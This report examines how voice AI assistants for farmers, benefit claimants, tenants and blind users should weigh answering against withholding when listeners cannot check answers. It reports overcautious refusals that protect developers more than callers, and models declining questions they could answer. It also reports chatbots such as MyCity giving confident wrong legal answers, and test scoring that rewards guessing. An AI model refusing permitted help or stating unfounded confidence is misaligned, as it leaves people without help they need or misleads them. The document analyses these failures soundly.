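A farmer can't remove pesticide from a field after spraying it. Too little may waste money and leave the pest alive, while too much can damage the crop and endanger the person spraying. Babu and Ramadugo warn that a farmer could lose the entire crop to a wrong dose. The Wadhwani Foundation's *AI in agriculture* makes a similar point about wrong sowing dates and pesticide recommendations, and adds that developers haven't tested some of these AI tools in the field.

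Loans are also hard to undo. Bharat-VISTAAR helps farmers find credit and insurance, and its answers about eligibility can be wrong. Even a loan on the correct terms can ruin a farmer who borrows to buy the wrong treatment, because the debt remains after the crop fails. An assistant can safely explain how a loan works, but before it encourages anyone to borrow, it should offer a call with a person who can go through the household's finances.

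A national system can also spread a mistake further than one shopkeeper can, because a wrong page in Bharat-VISTAAR's library could reach every farmer who asks about that crop. At the error rate Krishi Sathi reported, the platform's first 7.2 million queries would have produced about 178,000 wrong answers. Nobody has published the platform's actual rate, and many of the errors would be trivial.

Even good advice can cause trouble if everyone follows it. The Secretariat, an Indian news outlet, says too many farmers may grow the same recommended crop and drive down its price. It also points out that nobody has settled who is responsible when a farmer loses money by following the AI.

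### What farmers do next

There is some evidence that farmers act on AI advice. In 2025 the Indian government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers. According to the Press Information Bureau, 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers changed their land preparation or sowing because of the forecasts.

Those farmers received a written forecast rather than phoning with a question, so the result can't show how many callers would follow a dose given over the phone, or whether the changes helped. But if even a third of callers act on what they hear, errors in the advice will affect how they farm.

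No published study seems to show what farmers do after an AI tells them it doesn't know. The call-centre survey found that many farmers still had their problem after getting advice, but it doesn't show whether they then asked a shopkeeper, guessed or left the crop alone. A helpline could start to find out by ringing back a sample of callers a few days later, including some who got an answer and some who didn't.

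### A safer answer about a spray

The system should give the tomato grower a dose if it can establish what he is treating and with which product. Bharati could begin, "You have tomatoes with white powder on the leaves. Is that right?" It should then ask which product he has and how much water his sprayer holds. If the tank holds 15 litres and the dose is 2 grams per litre, a figure invented for this example, the answer would be "For tomatoes, put 30 grams in a full tank. That's thirty, three zero."

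This spares him the multiplication. The helpline could also send a text message, which even a basic phone can receive, with the crop, the product and the dose. If he can't read it, he can ask a child or a neighbour to compare it with the packet before he sprays.

If the official advice has no dose for that product on tomatoes, the system should not give one, and should warn him against the guess he is most likely to make. It could say, "I don't have a safe dose for that on tomatoes. Don't use the dose for another crop. Shall I ask an adviser to ring you?" Bharati could make that offer only if Bharat-VISTAAR had a working link to human advisers who would ring before the mildew spread.

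Most questions don't need this much care. If a farmer asks for today's onion price in Jaipur, Bharati can name the market and the price, and the farmer can compare that price with what traders there offer.

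## Legal and benefit questions asked by voice

In April 2023, villagers in Biwan, south of New Delhi, began asking Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot, about scholarships, pensions for their parents and government payments that had stopped. It takes spoken questions and speaks its answers, so people who can't read a government website can still ask what they are entitled to. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about a benefit or a legal right can lose money or a home. The mistake can also stay hidden for months, whereas a farmer who sprays the wrong dose may see the damage within days.

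### How Jugalbandi answers

Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* describes how the chatbot worked in 2023. One model transcribes the villager's voice message and another translates it into English. A GPT model then retrieves information about the relevant government programme. The software translates the answer back, and a synthetic voice reads it out. A mistake at any step can change the answer, and the villager hears only the final version.

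In *AI, Justice, and the Ecosystem Approach*, Gupta and Banerjee, two people behind the project, write that the chatbot draws on expert-checked material. This should reduce invented answers, but it also limits what the chatbot can cover. Soon after its launch, it covered 171 of about 20,000 government programmes. If it finds nothing for a widow who asks about pensions, she may still qualify under a programme it doesn't cover. An honest reply would be, "I found nothing, but I only know a few of the programmes. Ask at the service centre too."

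The reply comes as both text and audio, according to the ABA Journal's *Could generative AI help break down language barriers*, so a user can replay it or forward it to a relative who reads. This is an advantage over an ordinary phone call. One student in Biwan liked getting "one answer at a time" instead of a long list of links. She had typed her question, so she could probably have checked the answer elsewhere, but a user who can't read has only the one answer.

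Little is known about how often those answers are right. A researcher on the project told Microsoft that the models "do make errors", and *Microsoft-backed group aims to bridge language gap with AI assistant* (Soni and Malik, 2023) reported that the chatbot sometimes gave convincing but made-up answers. Neither account gives an error rate.

### Filling in a form by phone

Errors are easier to count when a voice system records facts the caller already knows. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes an agent that fills in a form over the phone. ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, is piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care before and after birth.

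The agent asks one question at a time. A speech recogniser transcribes the answer, a language model picks out the name, number or date, and fixed rules check it and choose the next question. If a phone number doesn't have ten digits, or a baby's birth date is in the future, the agent asks again. But a phone number with one wrong digit passes the check because it still has ten.

FormBharo doesn't read answers back. In their tests, the researchers marked a reply wrong if it repeated the caller's name, number or date. The caller instead hears a short acknowledgement such as "Theek hai" ("All right"), which can follow a misheard answer as easily as a correct one. The next question sounds normal after a wrong digit, but it can reveal other mistakes. If the system records a pregnant woman as not pregnant, for example, it will ask for her baby's name, and she will probably object.

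To test the system, five women recorded answers under four conditions, such as in a noisy room or far from the microphone. The researchers combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls. The table covers four of the 11 language models tested and gives the percentage of form fields that were correct at the end of a call. The first column shows results with perfect transcripts, and the others show results with transcripts from three speech recognisers.

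| Language model | Perfect transcript | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.00 | 92.50 | 90.74 | 87.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95 | 89.37 | 89.97 | 84.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.66 | 93.01 | 91.55 | 84.54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.56 | 58.66 | 90.92 | 86.09 |

All four models were almost perfect when given error-free transcripts, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all the errors. Dalmia and colleagues chose Scribe v2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which together got 7.5% of fields wrong. A caller answers 8 to 11 questions, depending on her situation, so if errors fell at random, only 42% to 54% of forms would be free of mistakes.

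Real callers could get better or worse results than the scripted ones. The researchers deliberately chose names that are hard to transcribe, but no scripted caller gave an incomplete answer or corrected herself. The paper gives no error rate from the pilot.

Dalmia and colleagues warn that a wrong entry could delay or deny a mother's access to care. If the system records the wrong phone number, the programme's messages may go to a stranger while the mother, who heard "All right", waits for them. She can also lose out when the system detects a problem, because it ends the call and marks the form incomplete if it can't get a valid answer about her district or month of pregnancy after a few tries. Passing her number to a health worker would be better.

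Read-back suits this task well because a mother may know her phone number by heart, and the form gives no advice that an accurate read-back could make more convincing. In Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment, listeners found about half the errors in sentences they had just spoken. If mothers caught half the wrong entries and the system recorded their corrections properly, the error rate would fall from 7.5% to just under 4%. To save time, the agent could read back only phone numbers and dates, where a mistake is least likely to be revealed by an odd question later. Dalmia and colleagues call for ways to confirm or correct entries before anyone uses the system at scale.

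### MyCity's wrong answers

A caller may notice a mistake in her own phone number but not in an answer about rent law. New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how ordinary a wrong legal answer can look. The text system launched in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what reporters found when they tested it in 2024. The chatbot told users that businesses could refuse cash, contrary to a 2020 city law. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also gave answers that would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips.

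Shops in much of the United States can refuse cash, so a shopkeeper would have little reason to doubt that answer, especially from a city website. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the city's small business commissioner had mentioned an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds and said, "That can’t happen to government." He thought the city couldn't risk losing people's trust even once.

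The city kept the chatbot running, improved some of its answers, and added a disclaimer telling users not to treat its responses as legal advice. It also seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. The disclaimer was of little use to business owners who needed to know what the law required. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken it down.

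The reporters could compare the answers with the law. If a voice assistant tells a tenant who can't read well that landlords are allowed to refuse her voucher, she will probably just look for another flat.

### Mistakes that surface too late

A mistake in a legal or benefit answer can go unnoticed for much longer than a wrong exit, which a driver usually discovers within minutes. If an assistant tells a woman that she has 30 days to appeal the loss of a benefit when she has ten, she'll have no sign of the mistake until the appeal office turns her away. A man who signs a settlement because an assistant called it routine may discover what he gave up only when he tries to claim it.

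KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call that John McGing made on behalf of his son to the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. He wanted to know how to prevent overpayments, which the government can later demand back. An AI phone bot kept giving him canned answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person. McGing used to work for the agency, so he could tell the answers were useless. A plausible wrong answer would have been more dangerous, because a family could spend the extra money long before the agency asked for it back.

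This delay makes it hard for developers to learn from mistakes. Callers surveyed at the end of the call will say they are satisfied, and when they later learn of the error, they may not connect it with the assistant.

### How little anyone has measured

No published study seems to show how often spoken legal answers are right, or what people who read little do after hearing a wrong one. Existing studies and reports mostly measure other things.

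The participants in *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces* (Chaitra, Voora and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the people this report covers. They were 15 low-income workers at an Indian university, three of whom had no formal education, and they were asked to find a suitable welfare scheme. All 15 got a list of schemes from Prabodhini, a voice app built on GPT-4o, in 49 seconds on average. Only nine got one from the government's own app, which had no Telugu version, and they took 118 seconds on average. But the researchers stopped timing when a list appeared, and they don't report whether the participants qualified for the schemes on it. They also cite research showing that people like these often accept the first satisfactory result, so participants might well accept a quick but wrong list.

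American services have published even less about accuracy. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) added a voice agent to its legal assistant, LIA, partly for people with limited literacy. It reports that LIA had more than 50,000 conversations in its first year, before it had a voice, but gives no error rate. Social Security's bot handled nearly 41% of calls by July 2025, according to KFF Health News. A former technology chief said her team had held back an earlier version because it needed more time to make the answers accurate. The stated aim of a later audit by the agency's inspector general, *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, was to check the phone service's performance figures, such as waiting times, rather than its answers.

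Some developers are moving more slowly. Students at Stanford Law School (2026) worked with legal teams on several prototypes, including one for a housing hotline, but none was ready for wide release by the summer.

### The pressure to refuse, and who would lose

Developers have reasons to refuse legal questions even when their systems could answer them well. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. S7263, a bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025, would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gave advice reserved for professionals such as lawyers. The easiest way for developers to avoid these risks is to tell every caller to consult a lawyer.

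Most poor people can't follow that advice. American legal aid organisations turn away about half of the eligible people who apply, and low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, according to the Pro Bono Institute's *AI and Technology Help Bridge Access to Justice*. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* reports that callers to one legal aid line in Virginia wait up to two hours for a team of seven paralegals and two attorneys. Social Security callers who chose to stay on hold for a person in June 2025 waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

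In India, by some measures, 80% of people can't get a lawyer, the ABA Journal reports, but handing a caller to a lawyer there doesn't have to depend on finding one privately. The national legal aid helpline, 15100, works in ten languages and can transfer callers to district legal services, according to a help guide from NALSA (2025), the authority that runs it. The government's legal chatbot, Nyaya Setu, launched on WhatsApp on January 1, 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'Nyaya Setu' Launched By Indian Govt On WhatsApp* says it connects users to volunteer lawyers when needed, but Outlook Money's *Free Legal Aid On WhatsApp* found navigation errors in the new service.

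A flat refusal therefore protects the developer more than the caller. Developers can do better under OpenAI's rule, which allows tailored advice if a professional is suitably involved.

### Where information turns into advice

Legal aid services usually deal with the problem by giving information but not advice. Information, such as an office's phone number or the time limit for an appeal, is the same for everyone, while advice applies the law to one person's case. For example, the D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center's new phone agent, L.E.S.L.Y., explains services and next steps but doesn't judge the merits of a case or recommend a strategy, according to *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* (Conrad, 2026).

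This is much better than voicemail, which used to take most of the centre's roughly 1,300 monthly calls. The distinction is easy to keep when a caller wants an office's phone number, but much harder when she asks about a deadline.

Suppose a woman who can't read finds a paper taped to her door and calls a legal aid line to ask, "How long do I have?" In this invented example, a landlord's notice gives tenants three days to pay, while court papers give them ten days to reply. A leaflet could list both deadlines as information, and a reader would check the paper to see which applied. She can't, so hearing both deadlines doesn't help her. If the voice agent asks what is on the paper and then tells her "You have ten days", it has applied the law to her case, which is what a lawyer does.

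Under a strict rule against advice, a caller who reads little would therefore get less help from the same facts than someone who reads easily. But letting the agent choose the deadline is risky, because the agent can't see the paper either and the caller may describe it wrongly.

The agent can avoid the choice by giving her the shorter deadline. It might say, "It could be as little as three days, so get help today. Don't sign anything yet. Shall I put you through to a housing lawyer?" If she really has ten days, she loses nothing by calling early. If the office is closed, the agent should take her number for an urgent callback and suggest she ask a neighbour to read her the heading and the date.

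The agent also has to recognise that this call is urgent. L.E.S.L.Y. can transfer a call to a person when the caller swears, raises their voice, sounds very frustrated or asks for a human, and staff can choose topics that trigger an immediate transfer. A woman who calmly mentions "a paper on my door" might not be transferred unless staff have included that phrase.

An agent should be most careful with answers that would make a caller give up, such as "You've missed the deadline" or "You don't qualify". A caller who is wrongly told that she may qualify could waste a day on an application and lose a day's pay, but if she is wrongly told that she doesn't, she may never apply. Even a missed deadline may not be final, because courts and benefit offices sometimes accept late papers when there is a good reason. The agent should leave these answers to a person who has seen the caller's papers.

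## What the cases share, where they differ, and when withholding an answer helps

In nearly every case so far, a wrong answer sounded as good as a right one, and the user had little to compare it with. The cases differ more in what the user would have done without an answer. A blind man at a kerb can cross the way he always has, but a blind woman with two identical pill bottles would have to guess. This difference affects how sure a system should be before it answers, as a simple calculation shows.

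### A rule for answering

Suppose a system has found an answer and must either give it or withhold it. Five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the answer is right
- B, the benefit to the user if it is right
- L, the loss if it is wrong and the user acts on it
- v, the catch rate
- W, the value of the fallback, which is negative if the fallback does harm

A right answer has probability p and is worth B. A wrong answer has probability 1 − p, and it does harm only if the user fails to catch it, which has probability 1 − v. On average, answering is therefore worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − v)L, and the system should answer if this is more than W. Solving for p gives the confidence the system needs:

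p* = (W + (1 − v)L) / (B + (1 − v)L)

The next table uses invented numbers. B is 1 and L is 9, so a wrong answer that the user acts on does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

| Situation | Catch rate (v) | Fallback (W) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can usually check, fallback is harmless | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| User catches half of the errors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| User can't check | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
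| User can't check, fallback is good | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| User can't check, fallback is bad | 0 | −3 | 0.60 |

When a person can't check the answer, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.64 to 0.90, which is the usual argument for more caution in speech. If that person also has a bad fallback, the threshold falls to 0.60. With these numbers, they should get an answer at slightly lower confidence than a reader who can check and has a harmless fallback.

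A fallback worth −3 is about as good as a guess that is right 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. More generally, if the fallback is the user's own guess, and they would not catch an error in either the guess or the app's answer, the threshold equals the chance that the guess is right, however large L is. For the woman with two bottles, that chance is 50%, so any app that does better than a coin toss improves her odds.

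If the fallback is as good as a right answer, the confidence threshold for answering rises to 1 and the system should never answer. A pharmacist who picks up the phone at once is nearly that good a fallback.

The formula unrealistically assumes that a mistake the user catches carries no penalty. In practice, the user still has to turn to the fallback. With a catch rate of 0.8 and a fallback of −3, the formula gives a threshold below zero, which would mean answering even when the answer is certainly wrong. Counting the fallback after a caught mistake gives a more sensible threshold of 0.23. The correction makes no difference when the catch rate is zero.

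The chance p that an answer is right must also account for mishearing. If a helpline has a 92% chance of hearing the question correctly, and a 95% chance of answering correctly when it does, p is about 0.87. That is too low to justify giving the answer to a caller who can't check it and has a neutral fallback.

### Chow's reject rule and penalties for guessing

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a similar rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify something. In the version presented in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a right one and c for declining. The system should decline if its best guess has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the rule above with B = 0, L = 1, v = 0 and W = −c.

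*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes that declining to answer is less than half as bad as giving a wrong answer, so the system declines whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. That assumption doesn't suit every spoken question. If the blind woman had three bottles instead of two, her own guess would be right a third of the time, and an app that was 40% sure would still improve her chances. It should tell her how unsure it is and offer to call someone.

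Chow also assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Any voice assistant that uses the rule has the same weakness.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied similar reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. They found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits doubt. They argue that this is why models keep making confident mistakes.

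They propose adding a confidence target to each question. A model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, the same as L in the example above. (For a target of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

An exam has no catch rate or fallback, but a developer could use the rule to choose the target. With the invented numbers and a harmless fallback, the same model's target would be 0.64 for people who can usually check the answer and 0.90 for people who can't. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because they depend on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a general test, but the developer of a single farm helpline knows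 the application, has some idea who calls, and can find out what callers do when they get no answer.

### The cases side by side

The next table applies the rule to eight questions from earlier sections. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

| Question | Would the user catch a wrong answer? | Fallback | Can the user undo the harm? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
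| What can I take for a headache with a blood thinner, at midnight? | Probably not | Poor: whatever is in the drawer | Perhaps not | Conservative answer |
| Which of these two pill bottles is this? | Probably not | Poor: a guess | Perhaps not | Answer with its uncertainty, or handover |
| Is the road clear? | Not in time | Good, for a trained pedestrian | No | Refusal to judge traffic |
| What is in this family photo? | Probably not | Fair: ask a relative or go without | Usually | Answer that says what is unclear |
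| Is this my exit? | Often, from road signs | Good: stay on the road | A missed exit, yes; a crash, no | Short answer, or "stay on this road" |
| How much fungicide should I mix? | Only if the answer names the crop | Uncertain: a neighbour or shopkeeper | No | Read-back, then a dose or handover |
| How long do I have to answer this court paper? | Not until it is too late | Poor, if the legal aid line is busy | Often not | The shorter deadline and handover |
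| What is today's onion price? | Yes, at the market | Fair: ask a trader | Mostly | Plain answer |

The catch rate is low for six of the eight questions, so it can't explain why those six need such different responses. The fallback explains more, as the pedestrian and the woman with the pill bottles show. Whether the harm is permanent also matters, and the rule includes it in L.

*Stricter honesty* has an advantage that the formula doesn't show. It lets users decide whether to rely on an answer, and they know their fallback, which the system seldom does. If an assistant says it is fairly sure but not certain, someone who lives above a pharmacy can go downstairs and ask, while someone far from one can decide that the answer is good enough. This works for the pill bottles and the photo, but it works badly at the kerb, where the user can't wait to weigh the answer, and on the motorway, where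 a caveat uses up the time needed to change lanes.

*Conservative answering* reduces both B and L. Suppose the full answer to the headache question is worth 1 if right and −9 if wrong, as before, while "Don't take ibuprofen" is worth 0.6 if right and −0.5 if wrong. If the user can't check, the fallback is neutral, and both answers are equally likely to be right, the system should withhold both below about 45% confidence, give the partial answer between 45% and 96%, and give the full one above that. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a partial answer is often the best choice for someone who can't check. This works only when one kind of mistake does much less harm than the other. A tenant loses little by acting on a deadline that is too early, but no partial answer is safer when the question is which bottle holds the 200 mg tablets.

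*Refusal* makes sense only if the system could never be confident enough to answer, or if speaking is itself harmful. Of the questions in the table, only the one about traffic meets both conditions, the second because the assistant's voice can mask the sound of a car.

*Handover* improves the fallback. If a helpline can put a caller through to an adviser, and this raises the value of the fallback from −3 to 0.5, the confidence needed to answer rises from 0.60 to 0.95. So a service should withhold more answers during the day, when advisers are on duty, than at midnight. Offering a transfer adds little if the caller then waits two hours and hangs up.

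### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

To use the rule, a system needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers measured the model's confidence in its answers, then let it abstain in 1,000 trials. It abstained more often when its confidence was low, so the measure contained useful information.

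But without instructions on when to abstain, Gemma answered unless its confidence was below 38.6%. That threshold would suit a test where a wrong answer lost about 0.6 of a point. For a medicine question where L is 9 and the user cannot check the answer, an answer with a 50% chance of being right is worth −4 on average, much worse than a neutral fallback. Gemma did abstain more often when the researchers gave it a higher threshold, so a developer can at least make a model more cautious.

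A model can abstain more often without abstaining at the right point. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper about stated scoring rules in open models, draws this distinction. In a 50-question test reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

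Whether that is a good trade depends on the fallback. With the invented numbers and a neutral fallback, withholding a right answer loses 1 and withholding a wrong one gains 9, so preventing one mistake justifies losing up to nine right answers. If the fallback is worth −3, withholding a right answer loses 4 and withholding a wrong one gains only 6. Preventing one mistake then justifies losing at most one and a half right answers, so a system that declines too readily soon does more harm than good.

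Asking a model how confident it is may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average when explaining their reasoning, regardless of how good the explanation was. If a model's stated confidence were always 94%, a rule that withholds answers below a threshold of 0.90 would never withhold any.

These experiments used text, and the models were small or are now old, so they don't show how well today's voice assistants estimate their own accuracy. Current models may do much better. A developer can test this by asking the assistant the same spoken questions at different confidence targets and comparing accuracy and error rates, a kind of check that Kalai and colleagues suggest for text. If raising the target mainly removes right answers, the model's confidence is a poor basis for withholding answers.

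### What listeners make of "probably"

A hedge works only if the model uses a word that matches its confidence and the listener takes that word to mean roughly the same level of confidence.

The first step often fails. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. According to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, models hedge too little because they lean towards sounding helpful and decisive. They are also less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. If voice assistants behave the same way, a frightened user with chest pain would hear less about uncertainty than someone asking about a cold.

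Training can help with this step. The same review describes a method that made models' hedges match their confidence more closely. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model trained to hedge conveyed its confidence better on one set of questions than models that stated theirs as a number.

The second step is harder for a developer to control, because people disagree about what hedges mean. The same paper gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", and describes both 30% and 70% as reasonable estimates of the speaker's confidence. Suppose two people are each choosing between two bottles and think their own guess would be right half the time. Both hear "I believe it's the 200 milligram bottle". The one who takes this to mean 70% should follow the answer, while the one who takes it to mean 30% should pick the other bottle.

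Tone of voice may also change how sure an answer sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* notes that people often judge a speaker's certainty by intonation, pitch and hesitation, although it did not measure their effect. Voice assistants now produce these cues. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a June 2025 update gave ChatGPT's voice subtler intonation and realistic pauses and emphases. The stated purpose was to sound natural, so a pause needn't mean that the model is less sure. Listeners may distrust a good answer because of a pause, or miss the doubt in a "probably" that is said briskly and cheerfully.

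There seem to be no published experiments on whether people notice a current voice assistant's hedges and give them the right weight. In the written test described earlier, tentative wording barely changed how confident a chatbot's replies sounded. Speech could convey doubt better than text, because listeners can't skim past "probably", or worse, because they can't go back to it. Until someone tests this, designers should have the assistant state its doubt in words the user can act on, such as "I can't see the last digit", and in a tone that doesn't contradict those words.

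### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition asks them to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible, but it doesn't set a threshold for withholding an answer because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before. It also ranks "no answer" the same whether the user then calls a pharmacist or guesses.

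OpenAI's guidance on speech concerns style. It asks models to keep spoken replies short and conversational and to avoid repeating what the user said. This suits small talk, but it discourages read-back, which farmers and people filling in forms need. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, which leaves listeners with phrases like "I believe". It also lets models put a caveat at the end of a reply, where listeners who have already made up their minds may ignore it.

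Models should answer medical, legal and financial questions with information, not definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT also has a general notice telling users to check important facts. A person who reads little may have no way to check them.

In one of the document's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, and the model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI rightly rejects both a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pills are ibuprofen. But a blind user may have sent the photo because she can't read the name, so asking her to turn the bottle or move it closer would be more useful. OpenAI has since revised the document, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current edition may handle some of these problems better.

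Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". They object to needless disclaimers and to vague answers given out of caution, and warn that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. In terms of the rule, they are asking Claude not to assume that W is zero. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people involved are.

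Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also asks Claude to consider its probable situation and who it is probably talking to. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can tell it more, for example that it may be talking with "emotionally vulnerable people". That instruction should make Claude more careful about medication thresholds. Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

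People who can't check an answer aren't necessarily emotionally vulnerable. A driver may be a robust adult who just can't look down. Instead of labelling callers as vulnerable, the operator of a farm helpline could write, "Callers will hear your answer once and may not be able to read the packet." This tells the model about the setting and also rules out replies such as "check the label".

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always live up to its document.

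### Who decides how cautious to be

A system could detect the setting and adjust its caution, the user could choose, or the developer could set one standard for all speech.

Some settings are easy to detect, such as a speaker without a screen or an app running in CarPlay. Even then, someone may be able to read an answer, since a caller may also receive texts and a car may have a passenger who can read. Guessing about the person is much less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 callers read little, and software that listens to their speech correctly flags 80 of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would wrongly flag 90 people, more than half of everyone it flagged, and miss 20 who read little.

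The two kinds of mistake can do very different amounts of harm. Take an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, with L at 9 and a neutral fallback. Giving it to someone who can't check is worth −2 on average, while withholding it from someone who would catch 80% of errors loses only 0.16. With these numbers, a system that is unsure of the setting should assume that the user can't check. If the fallback is bad, though, this assumption can do more harm than good, because the fallback will harm people who are wrongly denied an answer.

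Detection also raises a privacy problem. If an app records that someone uses a screen reader, it has probably recorded a disability. Software that infers age or education from a voice collects information the user never offered. To decide how to phrase an answer, the system needs to establish only whether the user can look at something now. The device can often determine this without storing anything about the person, and the assistant can ask when it can't.

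Letting users choose how careful the assistant should be avoids much of the guesswork, and users can best judge their own fallback. But people who struggle with menus are the least likely to find a setting, so the assistant should accept a choice made in passing, such as "I'm driving" or "I can't read the packet". Anthropic asks Claude to be less wary of instructions that make it more cautious than of ones that unlock riskier behaviour. A voice assistant should likewise let users ask for more care in a single sentence, but tell them the error rate before they choose less.

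A single standard for a whole group would suit blind people or older adults poorly, because their ability to check an answer depends on the question. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) took the group approach for users aged 13 to 17, introducing separate principles on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

Group rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a developer required 90% confidence before an app could answer any blind user, because blind users can't check a label by eye. At 70% confidence, the app would withhold its answer and leave the woman with two pill bottles to guess, which would make a wrong dose more likely. The rule would also give her fewer answers than a sighted person gets from the same app, as the refusal to describe faces did.

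A single standard for all speech treats everyone alike and doesn't require detecting who can check the answer. A single confidence threshold, however, would withhold answers from people who have a transcript in front of them, and it would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. A single standard works much better for the form of an answer. A developer can require every spoken reply to put an important doubt near the beginning, name the drug or crop, and avoid assuming that the user can read. These requirements make replies a few words longer for sighted users and need no information about anyone's eyesight. The threshold should depend on the question, the setting and whatever the user has said about what they can check.

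### One standard of honesty

Answers in every medium should meet the same standard of honesty, and only the way they express it should change. Whether people read an answer or hear it, they should end up about as confident as the evidence justifies. Asking for "stricter honesty" in speech can suggest that text may be less honest.

An answer that meets that standard on a screen can fail it when read aloud. A tomato grower reading a fungicide dose may notice that it links to a page about peas. A grower who only hears the dose can't see the link, so the spoken answer has to include the words "for peas" to be as honest as the written one.

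A spoken answer can't include everything a careful writer would, so it should claim less but still state the doubt. When a map may be out of date, for example, a driver needs a reminder to follow the signs but doesn't need to hear how old the map is.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites an argument by Yona and colleagues that users can trust a system with incomplete knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. Such trust is especially valuable to people who can't check individual answers, because they have little else to judge them by. But it depends on the system's hedges being accurate, and current evidence doesn't guarantee that they are.

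An honest answer can still be the wrong one to give. For example, a blind man at the kerb might step out even if the assistant accurately expresses its doubt about the traffic.
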